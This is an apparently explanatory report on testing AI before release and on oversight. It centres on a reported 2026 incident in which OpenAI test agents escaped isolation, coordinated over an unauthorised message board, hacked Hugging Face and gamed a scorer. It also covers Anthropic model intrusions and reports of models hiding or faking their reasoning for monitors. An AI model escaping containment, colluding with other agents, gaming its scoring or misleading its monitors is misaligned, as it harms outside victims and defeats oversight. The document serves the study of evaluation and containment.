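The risk of theft makes training harder to reverse than release. If a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, its developer can stop customers misusing it by closing access. But once the weights exist, a thief can take them even if the company has stopped training and never releases the model. METR points out that governments require researchers who study dangerous pathogens to take strong security measures long before anyone uses the results, and wants the same for the most powerful AI.

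METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before many employees start using a model. It also recommends that they forecast what the next model will be able to do, and not build one that their protections couldn't handle. It wants better security for model weights, better monitoring of internal use, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. It also wants companies to publish how they decide to build more powerful models and how they will disclose dangerous abilities, though it doesn't ask them to reveal everything, since secrecy gives some protection against theft.

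METR still considers testing before release necessary, particularly to prevent outsiders from misusing a model. It presented the earlier harms as possibilities and cited no actual case, but there was one eighteen months later.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, which were running with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI used only internally, about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, was mainly responsible.

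OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies the control of AI systems, to investigate. Two METR employees and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate environments, had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheats.

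The investigators thought the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. This fits METR's category of a model pursuing an unintended goal, although the goal was a good test score rather than freedom or power.

Such behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (getting models to pursue the aims their developers intend) as of security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

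The outside investigators couldn't check that part of the story because, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They examined the attack but not the weeks before it, when the company might have prevented it. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing the warning signs. METR also says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where METR's report notes otherwise.

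Anthropic had similar problems. On 30 July it disclosed that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic had meant to seal these test environments off from the internet. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported in early October that METR was investigating Anthropic's incidents too.

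Apollo Research argues that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A rule requiring tests before release might not have applied to that model anyway, since OpenAI used it only internally.

The incident strongly supports METR's claim that models can cause harm before release. It gives less support to the recommendation to test earlier, because the agents attacked Hugging Face during an early test. More tests in the same poorly isolated environment would have given them more opportunities to attack. Better isolation and monitoring, which METR also recommended, would have helped more.

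### Controlled access and containment

Controlled access limits who can use a model but not what the model can reach. People who call expert testing the safe option often assume that controlled access limits both.

Testing can be riskier than ordinary use in one respect, because testers often remove safeguards to see what a model can do without them. OpenAI claims in its technical report on the incident that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the company was supervising its customers' agents more closely than its own. But OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this claim because it sells those products, and the guardrails might have detected the attack without stopping it.

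Public release would not necessarily have been safer. In a company's own test, staff can stop every agent and keep full records for investigators. If OpenAI had released the same model with the same reduced safeguards, criminals could have used it against any target. But the incidents show that controlled testing can also harm outsiders. Like the victims of the GTG-1002 hackers, Hugging Face and the organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not agreed to take part. California sued OpenAI in November, calling it a "public nuisance" (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*).

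As a sensible precaution, developers could start with tests in which another model simulates the tools, as OpenAI did with its employees' coding sessions. They could then give the model real tools on isolated computers that human attackers had already tried and failed to escape. They would remove safeguards only after that isolation had held. OpenAI now plans stronger network protections, regular automated security tests and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning.

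These measures may not be enough for much stronger models. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier testing and tighter isolation would help, but that it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

### Why early tests can mislead

If harm can start during training, testing from the beginning seems natural. OpenAI says it has supported independent tests of early checkpoints (copies of a model saved during development) since GPT-4. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it said that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates for launch.

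A developer that relies on a poor result from an early checkpoint could badly underestimate the model it releases. Suppose an early version succeeds at a simulated attack 2% of the time and the final version 20% of the time. In ten attempts, the early version has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and the final version has an 89% chance.

An ability found in early testing is a useful warning, since further training usually strengthens it. Early testing is a less reliable guide to how a model tends to behave, because later training can remove a bad habit or introduce a new one. For example, OpenAI couldn't have found GPT-4o's flattery by testing the model before the update that caused it.

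Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. If a test wrongly raises the alarm 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, a developer who runs it on 20 checkpoints has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Staff who keep stopping expensive training runs for nothing may start to ignore the warnings. A higher threshold for raising the alarm would reduce false alarms but make the test more likely to miss a real problem.

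Some tests are much easier to repeat during development than others. AISI estimated that a run on its simulated networks with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so ten runs on each of 20 checkpoints would cost $17,000. A leading developer could easily afford that, even if a newer model cost several times as much to run. But nobody could repeat the eight-week biology trial for every checkpoint, and expert red-teamers already complain about having only days with a finished model.

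This favours running cheap automated tests often and using the results to decide when to bring in human testers. A jump in general ability, a new kind of cheating or an attempt to leave the test environment would be a good reason to pause and look more closely. The agents' behaviour in May would have counted as the last of these.

Another reason to test models early is that some may hide their aims. In a paper on assessing models during training, Apollo Research considers a "scheming" model, one that secretly works towards goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model would escape detection only if it was good at acting covertly and its reasoning was hard to read. An early version may lack one of these traits even if the finished model has both. Testing during training is therefore worthwhile if scheming is much easier to detect at that stage. Apollo accepts that it may not be, because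 scheming could develop in a way that nobody can detect at any point.

### What governments see before release

On 30 June 2026, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic promised the US government that it would give designated officials early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised computing power for government testing and technical staff to work alongside the testers.

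President Trump's executive order of 2 June called for a voluntary version of this for the whole industry. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order told agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before showing it to other trusted partners. Officials would see the model before the limited release that gives defenders a lead.

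The government was influencing releases even before the framework was ready. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that OpenAI, at the administration's request, would first offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic wanted officials to replace such case-by-case decisions with a formal process.

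Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the White House finalised the framework in August. The White House didn't publish the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders can't tell exactly what developers have agreed to, or check whether they have done it.

They may not see the results either. In June officials reportedly told CAISI, the government's testing centre, to stop publishing its AI evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. CAISI still published assessments of two Chinese models in July. It has since stopped releasing its regular assessments and has no permanent head, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*.

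Britain's experience shows how easily a tester can lose voluntary access. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US had reviewed them. That month, AISI cited Anthropic as saying that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. By 12 October the administration had dropped the request, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume such access is permanent.

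The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress on 10 November, would make American reviews compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, which it could extend by another 30, to test whether the model could help with serious hacking or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could go ahead if it missed the deadline.

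The bill rightly requires a review of substantial changes, since updates and new tools can make old test results obsolete. But as MeriTalk describes the bill, the review starts when a developer plans to release or deploy the model, so a research model like the one that attacked Hugging Face might never be reviewed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could examine models that never reach a pre-release test. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that these evaluators will be able to watch models during training, follow decisions about how staff build and deploy them, and talk to employees. The company also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

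Anthropic has started to provide this access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which it published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun working with access like an employee's. It also said that SecureBio and Accenture were acting as evaluators, and that Anthropic was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the six-person METR team has company computers, office space and access to much the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The team can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of things like customer data and some details of how Anthropic's models work.

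Those are strong terms, but six people may not be enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell compares them with the much larger teams of examiners who work inside big banks. He expects the METR team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. The team will have to choose what to examine, and a report that finds no problems will be weak evidence about anything they had no time for.

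Accenture has more people but is less independent. Anthropic pays Accenture for its work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025. The evaluators who signed the open letter on embedding would rule out such a commercial relationship.

OpenAI acted later than Anthropic and promised less. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic. OpenAI gives each team the resources it thinks a particular assessment needs, rather than the general access an employee has.

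Apollo's six-person team will spend four months checking whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The team will examine whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

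METR's assignment at OpenAI seems particularly well chosen. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It can test checkpoints from the run and set its own priorities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also trying to get a high score, so similar problems may well begin in this kind of training.

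These arrangements let outsiders see much earlier stages than they could a year ago. But the evaluators at both companies are there by invitation, and the announcements describe what they will examine rather than what they have found.

### Models that might never come out

The more basic question of whether companies should release their strongest models at all emerged in November 2026. In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) cited more than two dozen unnamed sources and reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

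They worry about both the models' behaviour and people's ability to observe it. Reinforcement learning has made models more capable, but also better at earning rewards by getting around restrictions. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies and sell narrower products based on them, for work such as science or mathematics. This would stop criminals from looking for jailbreaks in a general-purpose version, but it would also end most of the discovery that comes from public use.

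A mathematics product would never have reached Heelan, who had a half-finished audit of Linux, or the game players who got GPT-3 to do arithmetic. Employees would still find some surprises, as OpenAI's did with its long-running model, but they have similar jobs and similar ideas about what a model is for. Developers would also have less real use to check their forecasts of rare failures against.

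Outsiders would find it harder to judge the companies' claims. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check that proof without the model, but they can't find out how many wrong proofs the model produced first or what else it can do. METR made a related point about image generators in 2025, arguing that people can learn to distrust realistic fakes if they know a machine can produce them.

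The loss would mainly affect the discovery of useful abilities, everyday failures and effects on users, which experts struggle to anticipate. It would be smaller for the most dangerous abilities, which attackers may be the first to find. OpenAI already kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking abilities from the public.

In reply to Mills, OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. Anthropic also said it might slow down or hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

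Anthropic's reply is close to what METR argued in January 2025. If this view is right, a model that stays inside the company needs at least as much outside testing as one that goes on sale. At present, a few small teams would have to do that work, and the companies can withdraw their access.
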